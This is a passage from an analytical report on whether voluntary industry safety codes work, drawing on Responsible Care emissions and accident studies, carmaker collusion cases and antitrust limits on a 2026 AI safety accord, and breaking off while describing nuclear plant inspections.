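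Some chemicals are much more toxic than others, so total pounds of pollution would be misleading. King and Lenox therefore weighted each of 246 chemicals by the inverse of the amount that triggers emergency reporting when it spills. That amount is one pound for the most dangerous chemicals, such as arsenic, and 5,000 pounds for fairly benign ones, such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

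Large plants also emit more than small ones, and making synthetic fibres is dirtier than bottling industrial gases. For each sector and year, King and Lenox fitted a curve that predicts a plant's emissions from its number of employees. A plant's relative emissions are the gap between what it actually released and what the curve predicts:

relative emissions = actual emissions − (*a* + *b* × size + *c* × size²)

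They estimated *a*, *b* and *c* separately for each sector and year, and put the gaps on a common scale. A plant with a positive score pollutes more than expected for its size and product. A firm's score is the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

Large firms, firms that dealt mostly in chemicals, and firms with well-known names were more likely to join. King and Lenox measured name recognition by asking business students which companies they recognised. The pattern fits Olson's theory, because such firms had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But firms were also more likely to join if they polluted more than others in their sector, or worked in a heavily polluting sector. The code therefore attracted companies that most needed to deflect scrutiny as well as those that most wanted to repair the industry's reputation.

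King and Lenox ran two kinds of model to test whether membership helped. The simpler one compares members with non-members after allowing for size, visibility and starting emissions. The other, a fixed-effects model, also removes any lasting difference between firms, such as having an old factory that is hard to clean up. A negative number in the table means members did worse.

| Members compared with non-members | Simpler model | Fixed-effects model |
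|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in relative emissions, 1990–1996 | −0.045, significant | −0.070, not significant |
| Change in the yearly rate of cutting total emissions once the code began | −0.091, significant | −0.108, significant |

The fixed-effects estimate in the top row relies only on firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. There were few of those, so the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence either way. This is less of a problem for the bottom row, which compares the years before and after the code, because every early member went through that change. In the simpler model, firms outside the association cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1989 than before, while members sped up by only about 2 points.

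King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that the code did harm, but more confident that it did no good. Their models explain only a small part of why some firms improved more than others. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms did, which would have made members look dirtier by comparison than they were.

The industry's total toxic emissions, weighted in the same way, fell by nearly half over the period. Only the comparison with non-members shows why an association would have been wrong to present this as a success for its code. King and Lenox suggest that the code may still deserve some credit for turning the attention of regulators and campaigners towards the firms that had not signed.

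### What the large firms were protecting

These results are a problem for the argument from concentration. Large firms such as DuPont joined the code, as Olson would predict, and they had enough at stake to want it to succeed. Yet the members as a group did no better than firms that had not joined.

What the large firms had at stake may be part of the explanation. A fishing village that overfishes runs out of fish, but a chemical company that pollutes a river loses money mainly if people find out and blame it. King and Lenox argue that the chemical industry's shared resource was its reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing what people think without changing what the factories do. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that Responsible Care seems to have raised chemical firms' share prices by making the public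 less afraid of chemical production. If so, the code benefited its members even though their emissions record was disappointing. The claim that AI companies will be careful because "their companies are at stake" has the same weakness, since a company may need to protect its image most of all.

Members also varied widely around the average. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) divides the industry into four groups. Leaders such as Dow and DuPont joined and probably did what the code required. Laggards joined for the legal and public protection and did little. Free riders, mostly small firms or firms with little chemical business, stayed out and did nothing. A few loners cleaned up without joining, perhaps to avoid being associated with the laggards. Lenox thinks the leaders tolerated the laggards because the code would have collapsed if the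 leaders had left, and its collapse would have hurt the leaders most.

Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* summarises interviews at 16 mid-sized member firms, which found a similar range. At some firms the code changed little beyond the paperwork, and others used it mainly for publicity. At the most committed firms, managers described it as a "whole new way of thinking". Yet all 16 could tell the public that they belonged to Responsible Care.

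So large firms can be willing to fund and maintain a code for years without being able to make the other members follow it. Antitrust law stops competitors from jointly boycotting a firm that breaks the rules, and a member that dislikes the association's demands can leave. Enforcement is also difficult financially because the association depends on its members' fees.

### Would the members have been dirtier anyway?

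Comparing members with non-members may give a biased result, because firms chose whether to join. Those that joined may have found pollution hardest to reduce and hoped to learn from the others. They would then have improved slowly with or without the code, and might have done worse without it. The bias could also run the other way if firms joined because they were already planning to clean up.

The economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this problem with instrumental variables. The method requires something that makes a firm more likely to join the code but has no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study. Suppose officials in New Jersey put pressure on Dow over a plant there. That makes Dow more likely to join Responsible Care, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the code, even though nothing in Louisiana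 has changed. If plants like the one in Louisiana then pollute less than similar plants outside the code, the code is probably the reason.

The instruments included the neighbourhoods of a firm's other plants and the share of those plants' pollution that strict federal air rules already covered. For firms with only one plant, the economists used facts such as whether the firm belonged to the trade association before the code existed. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another. That is questionable for a company like Dow, whose engineers presumably share what they learn between plants, though the instruments passed the standard statistical tests.

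An early version of the study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, shows why the correction matters. Between 1990 and 2000, toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among members and 2.6% a year among other firms, but members had started out dirtier and differed from other firms in many ways. Once the economists compared similar plants and allowed for the decision to join, members' advantage disappeared. Their main estimate of the code's effect ranged from a 2% reduction in pollution per employee to a 12% increase.

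The final version, published in 2013, covers more plants (3,278, owned by 1,759 firms) and has a worse result for the code. It finds that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so joining set a plant back roughly four years. Because the estimate changed so much between versions, the exact figure is less reliable than the finding that the code did not reduce pollution.

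Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also criticise King and Lenox's data. The earlier study estimated the size of plants in past years partly from a production figure that the plants reported themselves, and many plants seem to have misunderstood the form. A plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Such errors make any effect harder to detect. The newer study used yearly employment figures instead and still found no benefit.

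In the early version, the code's effect also did not differ significantly between large and small firms, so there is no sign that big companies took their promises more seriously because they had more at stake. The dirtiest plants responded somewhat better than the clean ones, as we would expect if codes work through shame and shared know-how. But the code significantly reduced pollution at only about 1% of the members' plants.

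### Accidents are a different story

The best evidence for Responsible Care comes from the same two economists. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same years and estimated that the code prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69.3%. The estimated reduction was 85.9% for accidents linked to failures in the chemical process or to breaches of the safety rules that the code covered.

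These effects are very large, and there are reasons to doubt their size. In the raw figures, members had more serious accidents than non-members, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* A serious accident is one that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital. In the model, members' higher rate is due to their more dangerous plants, and the model implies that without the code they would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the non-members' rate.

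The evidence is also thin, since the whole sample has only 304 accidents. In the slides, the main effect is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than most researchers use, and the effect on fatal accidents isn't significant at all. Matching each member plant with a similar plant outside the code gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the main estimate. The researchers calculate that even this smaller reduction saved $180 million a year.

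If the code prevented accidents but didn't reduce pollution, the reason may be financial. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that preventing accidents is cheap and pays for itself. An explosion destroys the company's own property, raises its insurance costs and exposes it to lawsuits. Much of prevention is looking for problems, which managers do when the chief executive asks about safety. Responsible Care made chief executives sign a yearly safety report and answer to their peers at quarterly regional meetings. Workers will usually cooperate, since they are the ones who get hurt. But cutting pollution often means buying new equipment, and a company may get little in return if the law doesn't restrict the chemical in question.

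This seriously qualifies the sceptics' case. A code without penalties may work for precautions that are cheap and mostly protect the company itself, because a firm then needs a reminder more than a threat. But the accident results don't show that the industry could police itself alone, since all the plants in the study, inside the code and outside it, were subject to federal workplace inspections and fines. The researchers conclude that self-regulation works best as a complement to regulation.

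### Does the threat of expulsion change who joins?

Responsible Care was one of several industry codes that American trade associations adopted around 1990. The codes differed considerably in who checked on members and what happened to those who fell short. Nash describes four of them as they stood in about 2000.

| Code | Members | Who checks | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Chemical makers | The firm itself, with an optional review by a team that includes industry managers | Exposure to other members |
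| Responsible Distribution Process | Chemical distributors | Outside inspectors, every three years | Expulsion |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative | Forestry and paper companies | The firm itself, with optional outside checks | Expulsion |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence | Textile makers | The firm itself | Peer pressure |

Lenox and Nash compared four trade association codes in 2003, using a sample of more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. In a solo paper that year, Lenox reported that dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the codes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the codes that avoided attracting poor performers had a history of expelling members.

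This makes sense, because a firm that expects to be expelled gains little from joining and might even end up with a worse reputation than if it had stayed away. But the evidence covers only four codes, and Lenox himself describes the link with expulsion as speculation. The industries also differed in their customers, products and applicable laws. Cause and effect may run the other way too, since an association whose members are mostly clean loses little by expelling the few that aren't.

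The chemical distributors' association became strict by expelling members that refused inspection. In 1995 it ended the membership of three companies that would not send their environmental policies to an outside verifier, and it later expelled nine more that would not allow inspectors on site. It did not publish the names of these twelve companies. Companies that failed an inspection had a year to fix the problem and pay for another one.

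The distributors' suppliers pushed for this strictness. Responsible Care required chemical makers to check on the firms that handled their products, so a distributor with a dozen suppliers might face a dozen different audits, and one compulsory inspection was less trouble. A group of 18 chemical makers also paid for more detailed visits, in which an inspector recorded how workers unloaded hazardous chemicals from trucks instead of checking for a written procedure. A distributor with a poor report could lose the business.

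Nash calls this "lead industry regulation" and suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. The large firms that spared one another were willing to discipline companies that depended on them. A dominant firm can threaten to stop buying from a supplier, or selling to a distributor, far more easily than it can punish a rival. This gives the argument from concentration some support, though its defenders usually focus on how large firms deal with rivals, not trading partners. There is better evidence that the distributors' code was strict than that it reduced pollution, which nobody had yet studied.

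The association behind Responsible Care tried milder measures before it turned to outside inspectors. From 1996 it gave a board committee the names of members that were falling behind, and in 2000 it decided to rank its 191 member companies on parts of the code and circulate the ranking among them. Some firms reportedly resigned under this pressure, but leaving a code doesn't necessarily make a firm safer.

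"I'm skeptical of the prospects of industry self-regulation," Lenox said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), though he added that some strategies could solve the problems he had found.

### What outside inspectors added

The chemical industry eventually adopted one of the main remedies its critics had recommended. In 2002 the association announced that every member would need a certificate from an independent auditor. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that the system began in 2005 and that auditors visited both headquarters and factories. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

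If the lack of inspection had been the whole problem, members should have started to improve faster than other firms. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), the final version of the study, tested this on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change over the same years at plants outside the code, which largely cancels out anything affecting the whole industry, such as a recession or a new law. Certification had no detectable effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used a similar method on 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

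King takes a more favourable view of the reforms. In his article for the Tuck School, he credits the industry with changing the programme's leadership, introducing outside verification and setting up a system to discipline members. He writes that his later research "seems to suggest" that these changes helped. But the paper he cites on members' environmental performance came out in 2005, the year certification began, so it can hardly show what certification achieved, and the two later studies are better evidence.

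Inspection most likely made so little difference because auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but did not limit its emissions. A company could therefore have excellent procedures and a valid certificate and still pollute heavily. By 2002 government rules also covered 75% of the activities in the original Responsible Care, up from 13% in 1988, so firms outside the code had to do much of the same work anyway.

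Results for another certificate are more encouraging. To be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems, a factory must pass an audit by an outside body. Vidovic and her colleagues reviewed the research on the standard in a 2013 draft. Several early studies found large benefits but used weak methods, such as asking the managers who had chosen the certificate whether it had worked. A 2005 study by King and others found no link between certification and lower emissions. But the two studies that the reviewers consider most systematic, by Potoski and Prakash in 2005 and Toffel in 2006, both found that certified factories reduced their pollution more than others did.

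This is puzzling, because the chemical association modelled its own certificate on ISO 14001. Pressure from customers may partly explain it. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would have to get ISO 14001 certificates, so a supplier that failed an audit could lose its contract. Ford was not satisfied with the chemical association's own reviews at the time and insisted on an independent audit. Factories that seek an ISO 14001 certificate may also be more serious about pollution than firms that need a certificate to stay in their trade association, although the better studies tried to allow for this.

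The evidence on certification complicates the sceptics' case but does not support the view that promises are enough. It suggests that an inspection helps only if the inspector measures something that matters and somebody acts on the result. King ranks a direct way of punishing violators first among the conditions for an effective programme, and impartial checks second. On paper, the Accord requires more of auditors than Responsible Care did, because they must assess whether a company's controls work, not just whether they exist, but it sets no penalty for a company that fails.

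### From toxic chemicals to AI

The chemical studies are probably the best available evidence on voluntary codes without penalties, but the comparison with AI has limits. Chemical plants pollute every day, and their pollution can be measured in pounds. King and Lenox could compare thousands of plants over ten years because the government had collected the figures, and they note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. An AI catastrophe would be rare and perhaps unprecedented, so a careless developer could go for years without one and have the same record as a careful developer.

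A voluntary code can hide poor safety performance more easily in AI than in chemicals. In 1995, an outsider could look up what a chemical plant had released into the air. Frontier developers mostly choose their own tests and thresholds, so their results are hard to compare even when they publish them. Without comparable results, nobody is likely to produce an equally good study of an AI code before the code has either worked or failed, so for now the case against unpoliced AI codes has to rest partly on analogy with the chemical industry.

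The accident results offer a more hopeful analogy, since a catastrophe is more like an explosion than a slow leak. If a developer can prevent a disaster by having its chief executive pay closer attention, or by fixing a known security weakness, then a code with no penalties may do real good. The Accord's internal teams and board committees could plausibly help with this. But delaying a release by two months is more like installing new pollution equipment. Chemical companies were also subject to decades of safety law, enforced by government inspectors who could fine them. AI developers face far less legal oversight of this kind.

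It is hard to say whether these findings apply to a group of six. Responsible Care had 160 members, so each could reasonably hope that nobody would notice its failings, and no member's departure would have mattered much unless it was one of the giants. A defender of the Accord can fairly say that Responsible Care shows what happens in a large group. But Nash points out that a few very large firms dominated the chemical, oil and forestry industries, and members' plants tended to be in the more concentrated branches of the chemical industry. Concentration seems to have helped the code form and survive, but there is no sign that it made members comply.

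Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in a footnote that in other concentrated industries, nearly every firm tends to join a code at about the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. Researchers have therefore learned more about codes that many firms declined to join than about codes that a few dominant firms all signed together. King and Lenox themselves name nuclear power as a possible success of the second kind, though they suspect that it owed much to the regulator backing the code.

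## The case that concentration works against safety

Some critics of the AI developers think concentration makes voluntary codes more dangerous rather than more reliable, because a few firms that can agree to be careful can also agree not to be. The firms might hold back a safety measure that one of them would otherwise have introduced, shut out smaller rivals in the name of safety, or write the rules that governments later impose on everyone.

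### Who writes the rules

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected when Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the leading developers agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Cohere joined the American voluntary commitments in September 2023 but is not among the six signers of the Accord. As Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Gomez warned that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would decide how fast the technology should advance. He did not want the rules written "by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has an obvious interest, since Cohere would have to live with rules chosen by its larger competitors, but so would many companies and countries that had no say in them.

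Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei means what he says. But Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that all of Amodei's proposals happen to benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. For example, Anthropic wants governments to require its competitors to do the kinds of testing and auditing it already does. Karpf also notes that Amodei, despite his worries, has not delayed selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

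Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. Suppose a new rule requires every developer to spend $20 million a year on audits. A company with $20 billion in sales would spend a thousandth of its revenue, while a start-up with $40 million in sales would spend half. The large company could sincerely support the rule on safety grounds and still welcome the start-up's closure.

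This suspicion crosses party lines. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues from the right that Amodei's fears conveniently hurt his competitors. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for both more regulation and antitrust exemptions.

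Amodei writes that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when this led people to accuse it of regulatory capture. A rule that suits Anthropic may also be a good rule. If Anthropic already runs a useful test, requiring its rivals to run it too protects the public and stops them from gaining an advantage by skipping it. Lawmakers can spare small firms the cost, as California did by applying Senate Bill 53's safety framework requirement only to large developers. The capture argument seems stronger as a warning about what the rules might leave out, because a dominant firm is unlikely to propose a duty it would find burdensome.

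Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They object to letting the companies set the terms of safety talks, but not to the talks themselves, and they propose a way to structure the talks until Washington provides better leadership.

### Bad promises may be easier to keep

The reasons a few firms might keep a good promise also apply to a bad one. Suppose five carmakers each sell a million cars a year, and a new device that cleans the exhaust costs $10 a car. The first company to fit it spends $10 million and earns an extra $15 million from buyers who want a cleaner car. A year later its rivals have copied the device and the extra sales disappear, but all five must keep paying for it. The first company gains $5 million in the first year and loses $10 million every year after.

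Each company would therefore like all five to leave the device out. It worries most that a rival will install one first and take its customers. A private agreement removes that worry and saves each company $10 million a year, while the public keeps breathing the fumes.

An agreement to hold back safety measures is also easier to police than a promise to be careful. An AI developer can break a promise to test its models thoroughly by testing less and not telling anyone. But if carmakers agree to leave out a safety device, one that breaks the agreement has to sell cars with the device in them, and its rivals can buy one and inspect it. Having few developers may therefore do more to hold a bad agreement together than a good one, although a developer could hide extra safety testing more easily than a carmaker could hide a new part.

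Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that AI companies could manage such an agreement, arguing that Zuckerberg wants no part of a cartel and that cutthroat competition seems to come naturally to technology executives. If he is right, collusion is less of a worry, but executives who are too competitive to agree to hold safety back may also be too competitive to keep a costly voluntary promise to improve it.

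### The American smog case

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to delay pollution controls. Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy* reported that the suit also listed seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators, though not as defendants. The government had encouraged the carmakers to work together on cleaner cars, but now alleged that they had used this cooperation to slow the work, starting as early as 1953.

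The suit focused on a "blow-by" device, which feeds unburned fuel from the crankcase back into the engine. General Motors had developed it, and it cost the buyer only $5 to $10. The carmakers fitted it to all cars from the 1963 models on, but the Justice Department said they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait.

The government also alleged that executives lied when they said they could not fit new exhaust controls to all their 1966 models. It claimed that the carmakers managed to do so only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices. It further accused the carmakers of using a patent-sharing agreement to hold down what they paid outsiders for pollution-control inventions. If these claims were true, the carmakers' cooperation delayed safety and weakened the outside inventors who could have exposed the delay.

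Before the suit, a federal grand jury spent 18 months gathering documents and testimony, but the government dismissed the jury without an indictment. The two sides then negotiated for eight months and settled through a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*. Several states and cities that hoped to sue for damages wanted the companies to admit liability. The companies refused to settle if they had to do so, and the decree of October 1969 included neither an admission nor a fine.

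The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential emissions technology and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). More than a decade later, the government still considered agreements to delay pollution controls dangerous. A later version of the decree, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), continued to prohibit them but expressly allowed joint research and joint statements to regulators. It also required the companies to license older pollution-control patents to anyone without charge and let the Justice Department inspect their records and interview their staff.

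The case is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests, because the companies denied the charges and the charges never went to trial. *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* records that the plaintiffs in the later private suits conceded that their case did not involve proving any specific delay.

### The German diesel case

The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition law, had a stronger case against German carmakers in 2021, because all of them acknowledged their part in the conduct. Only three companies took part: Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche. The Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) dates the conduct from June 2009 to October 2014.

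The case concerned a system that sprays a fluid called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more fluid, so the carmaker has to fit a larger tank or ask drivers to refill it more often. A company that expected its rivals to offer cleaner cars might have accepted the larger tank or more frequent refills.

The three companies discussed the emission-cleaning system at regular technical meetings, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*. The Commission, as quoted by EUbusiness, reasoned that by exchanging sensitive information they removed the uncertainty about whether any of them would clean beyond the legal requirement and how far a car could travel between refills. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said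 that they had the technology to go further than the law required, as DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reported.

The Commission learned of the cartel because Daimler confessed. In return, Daimler escaped a fine, while Volkswagen was fined €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to EFE's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case* notes that the Commission reduced the fines by 20% because it had never punished a case of this kind before. DieselNet describes the ruling as the first EU cartel decision based solely on restricting technical development, with no price fixing or sharing out of customers. The Commission had also suspected collusion over filters for petrol cars, but it dropped that part for lack of evidence.

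The Commission found that the companies had colluded without having to show that this made the air dirtier, because EU law treats an agreement to limit technical development as illegal in itself. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* points out that the decision did not even settle whether the cars met the emission standards or went beyond them, so the case does not establish how much pollution the collusion caused.

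The companies were already subject to legal limits on emissions, but they could still collude by agreeing to do no more than the legal minimum. A legal mandate for AI safety would therefore not remove the danger of collusion. Each company also knew what the others were doing, but the public did not benefit from this until the law gave one of them a good reason to confess. Daimler received immunity from fines, which a voluntary code cannot offer if it imposes none.

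The two car cases show that a few firms can collude against safety, but not how often this happens, because both are cases in which authorities acted. The AI developers have also publicly proposed to do more about safety, whereas the carmakers allegedly agreed in private to do less. But the Accord commits its signers to regular meetings on standards and best practices, and these could weaken safety even if nobody intended harm. If one developer had planned to spend two months testing a model for biological risks, and the group settled on two weeks as best practice, the standard would have made that developer less careful.

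### What rivals may agree to do

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But some, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are usually illegal "per se", which means a court will not consider the companies' reasons for them.

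A joint pause in AI development can create legal risk because it resembles an agreement to limit output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop work on any that fail. The other developers receive a warning and stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the danger has been investigated and reduced to an agreed level. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves.

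The table sets his three versions of a pause beside other forms of cooperation.

| What the developers do | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone whether to pause | Low | There is no agreement |
| They research safety methods together | Usually low | It can help each of them make a better product |
| They set a common testing standard | Depends on its terms | It could exclude small rivals or discourage stricter tests |
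| Each hires the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Substantial | One firm's failed test restricts another firm's output |
| They sign an agreement to pause | High | A court may treat it as a plain limit on output |
| They jointly cut off a developer that breaks the code | High | It is a group boycott |

The last row is a serious problem for anyone who wants the companies to police one another. Nvidia, which signed the Accord, sells chips that other developers need. If the other signers agreed with Nvidia that it would stop supplying any company that skipped its audits, the sanction would be very effective but quite possibly illegal. Nvidia would face less legal risk if it decided alone, since a supplier is usually free to choose its customers, though the law gives a dominant supplier less freedom.

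The companies could not count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition serves the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause in AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product.

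A credible pause requires firm commitments, notice of one another's test results, verification and consequences for cheating, but each of these creates legal risk for developers because it helps to prove that they have an agreement. A lawyer might therefore advise against the behaviour assumed in models where firms restrain themselves because they can see and respond to one another's restraint.

### The waiver request and the lawsuit

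Amodei addressed this problem in his essay of September 12, 2026. He wrote that the government need not take part in talks between developers, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that his company welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

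The request had little support in Washington. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Congress had not enacted one by September. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' bid as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

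On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get worse products for their money because of it. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country and are asking for an injunction and three times the loss they can prove.

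The complaint rests almost entirely on what the executives said in public. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It also relies on confirmation from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that OpenAI had already been working with its rivals Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the antitrust risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent.

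The plaintiffs object to private agreements among companies that are supposed to compete. They do not claim that the safety fears are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down by itself or asking the government for regulation. They may struggle to prove that an agreement existed. Executives who say publicly that the industry should slow down have not necessarily promised each other to do it, and Amodei would probably not have needed to ask for permission to negotiate if they already had a deal.

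### Does the law deter useful cooperation?

Felstead's worry about deterrence applies even to projects that would survive in court. He wrote in Lawfare in March 2026 that the perception of a threat from antitrust enforcers can alone deter a cautious company. A company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, treble damages and further suits by customers and states, so they may reasonably advise against a joint safety project that has, say, a 90% chance of being lawful.

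The September lawsuit makes this argument more persuasive, since a company that asks whether its plans are legal may now expect the question to be quoted against it. But the legal risk has not stopped all cooperation. OpenAI had been working with two of its rivals without an exemption, and all four defendants signed the Accord eleven days after the suit. However, the Accord does not include limits on the pace of development, and those limits are the part of Amodei's plan with the greatest antitrust risk. The companies may have left them out partly for fear of lawsuits, though they may also have preferred not to slow down.

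Other lawyers think the companies have more freedom than they suggest. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing legal routes leave considerable room for joint safety work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought the developers' incentives had already proved inadequate and preferred regulation in advance.

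The Chamber, a business lobby, chose its own panel and does not say how many experts answered, so the survey is hardly representative. Still, the panel showed little enthusiasm for exempting businesses from the law, which is notable given who chose it.

Guidance could come as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan that a company has described to it. The department could use such a letter to tell developers, for example, that they may share methods for detecting a dangerous model but not their release dates. The department and the FTC have also opened an inquiry into new guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and several commenters asked them to protect joint work on AI safety. But such guidance does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers from suing.

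Congress could offer more protection by exempting certain safety work, as it has done for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Critics such as Gomez would presumably ask who would monitor the companies. An exemption that removed the threat of prosecution without adding an outside observer would weaken the check that exposed the German carmakers.

The modified smog decree exempted any agreement that the carmakers submitted to the Justice Department and that the department approved in writing. AI developers could work under a similar compromise, in which officials review each joint standard before it takes effect and strike out any term that discourages stricter testing or burdens small rivals without good reason. The approval would need a firm legal basis, because informal encouragement offers little protection. The government sued the carmakers after encouraging them to cooperate.

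A mandate would avoid most of these difficulties. If a law required every frontier developer to stop work when a model reached a specified level of danger, the developers would not have to agree on anything, and complying would not be a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

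## Did small numbers or outside enforcement make successful codes work?

Some voluntary codes seem to have worked. American nuclear utilities have inspected one another's plants since the early 1980s, eight chemical companies gave up a toxic chemical that no law had banned, and four browser makers enforce rules on the companies that vouch for websites. Each case depended on a few powerful firms, as the argument from concentration would predict, but the firms bound by the codes also answered to somebody more powerful, so it is hard to tell which feature mattered.

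### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted a regulator to prescribe strict standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". In December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do that.

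INPO is a nonprofit funded by its members, whose chief executives fill most of the seats on its board. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company with the legal authority to run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it from the beginning. It had 27 members in 2007, down from roughly twice as many in the 1980s, before a series of mergers.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described how its inspections work. A team of about 20 people visits each site every two years. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the plant, and up to two more writing and reviewing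 their report. They watch the operators work in a simulator and examine how the plant runs its equipment and corrects its mistakes. INPO discourages box-ticking, so the report is not a checklist.

INPO then grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. In 2010 about 40% of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At a conference each autumn, INPO's president tells the chief executives every site's grade in a private room. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the larger dinner, INPO names only the plants with a 1.

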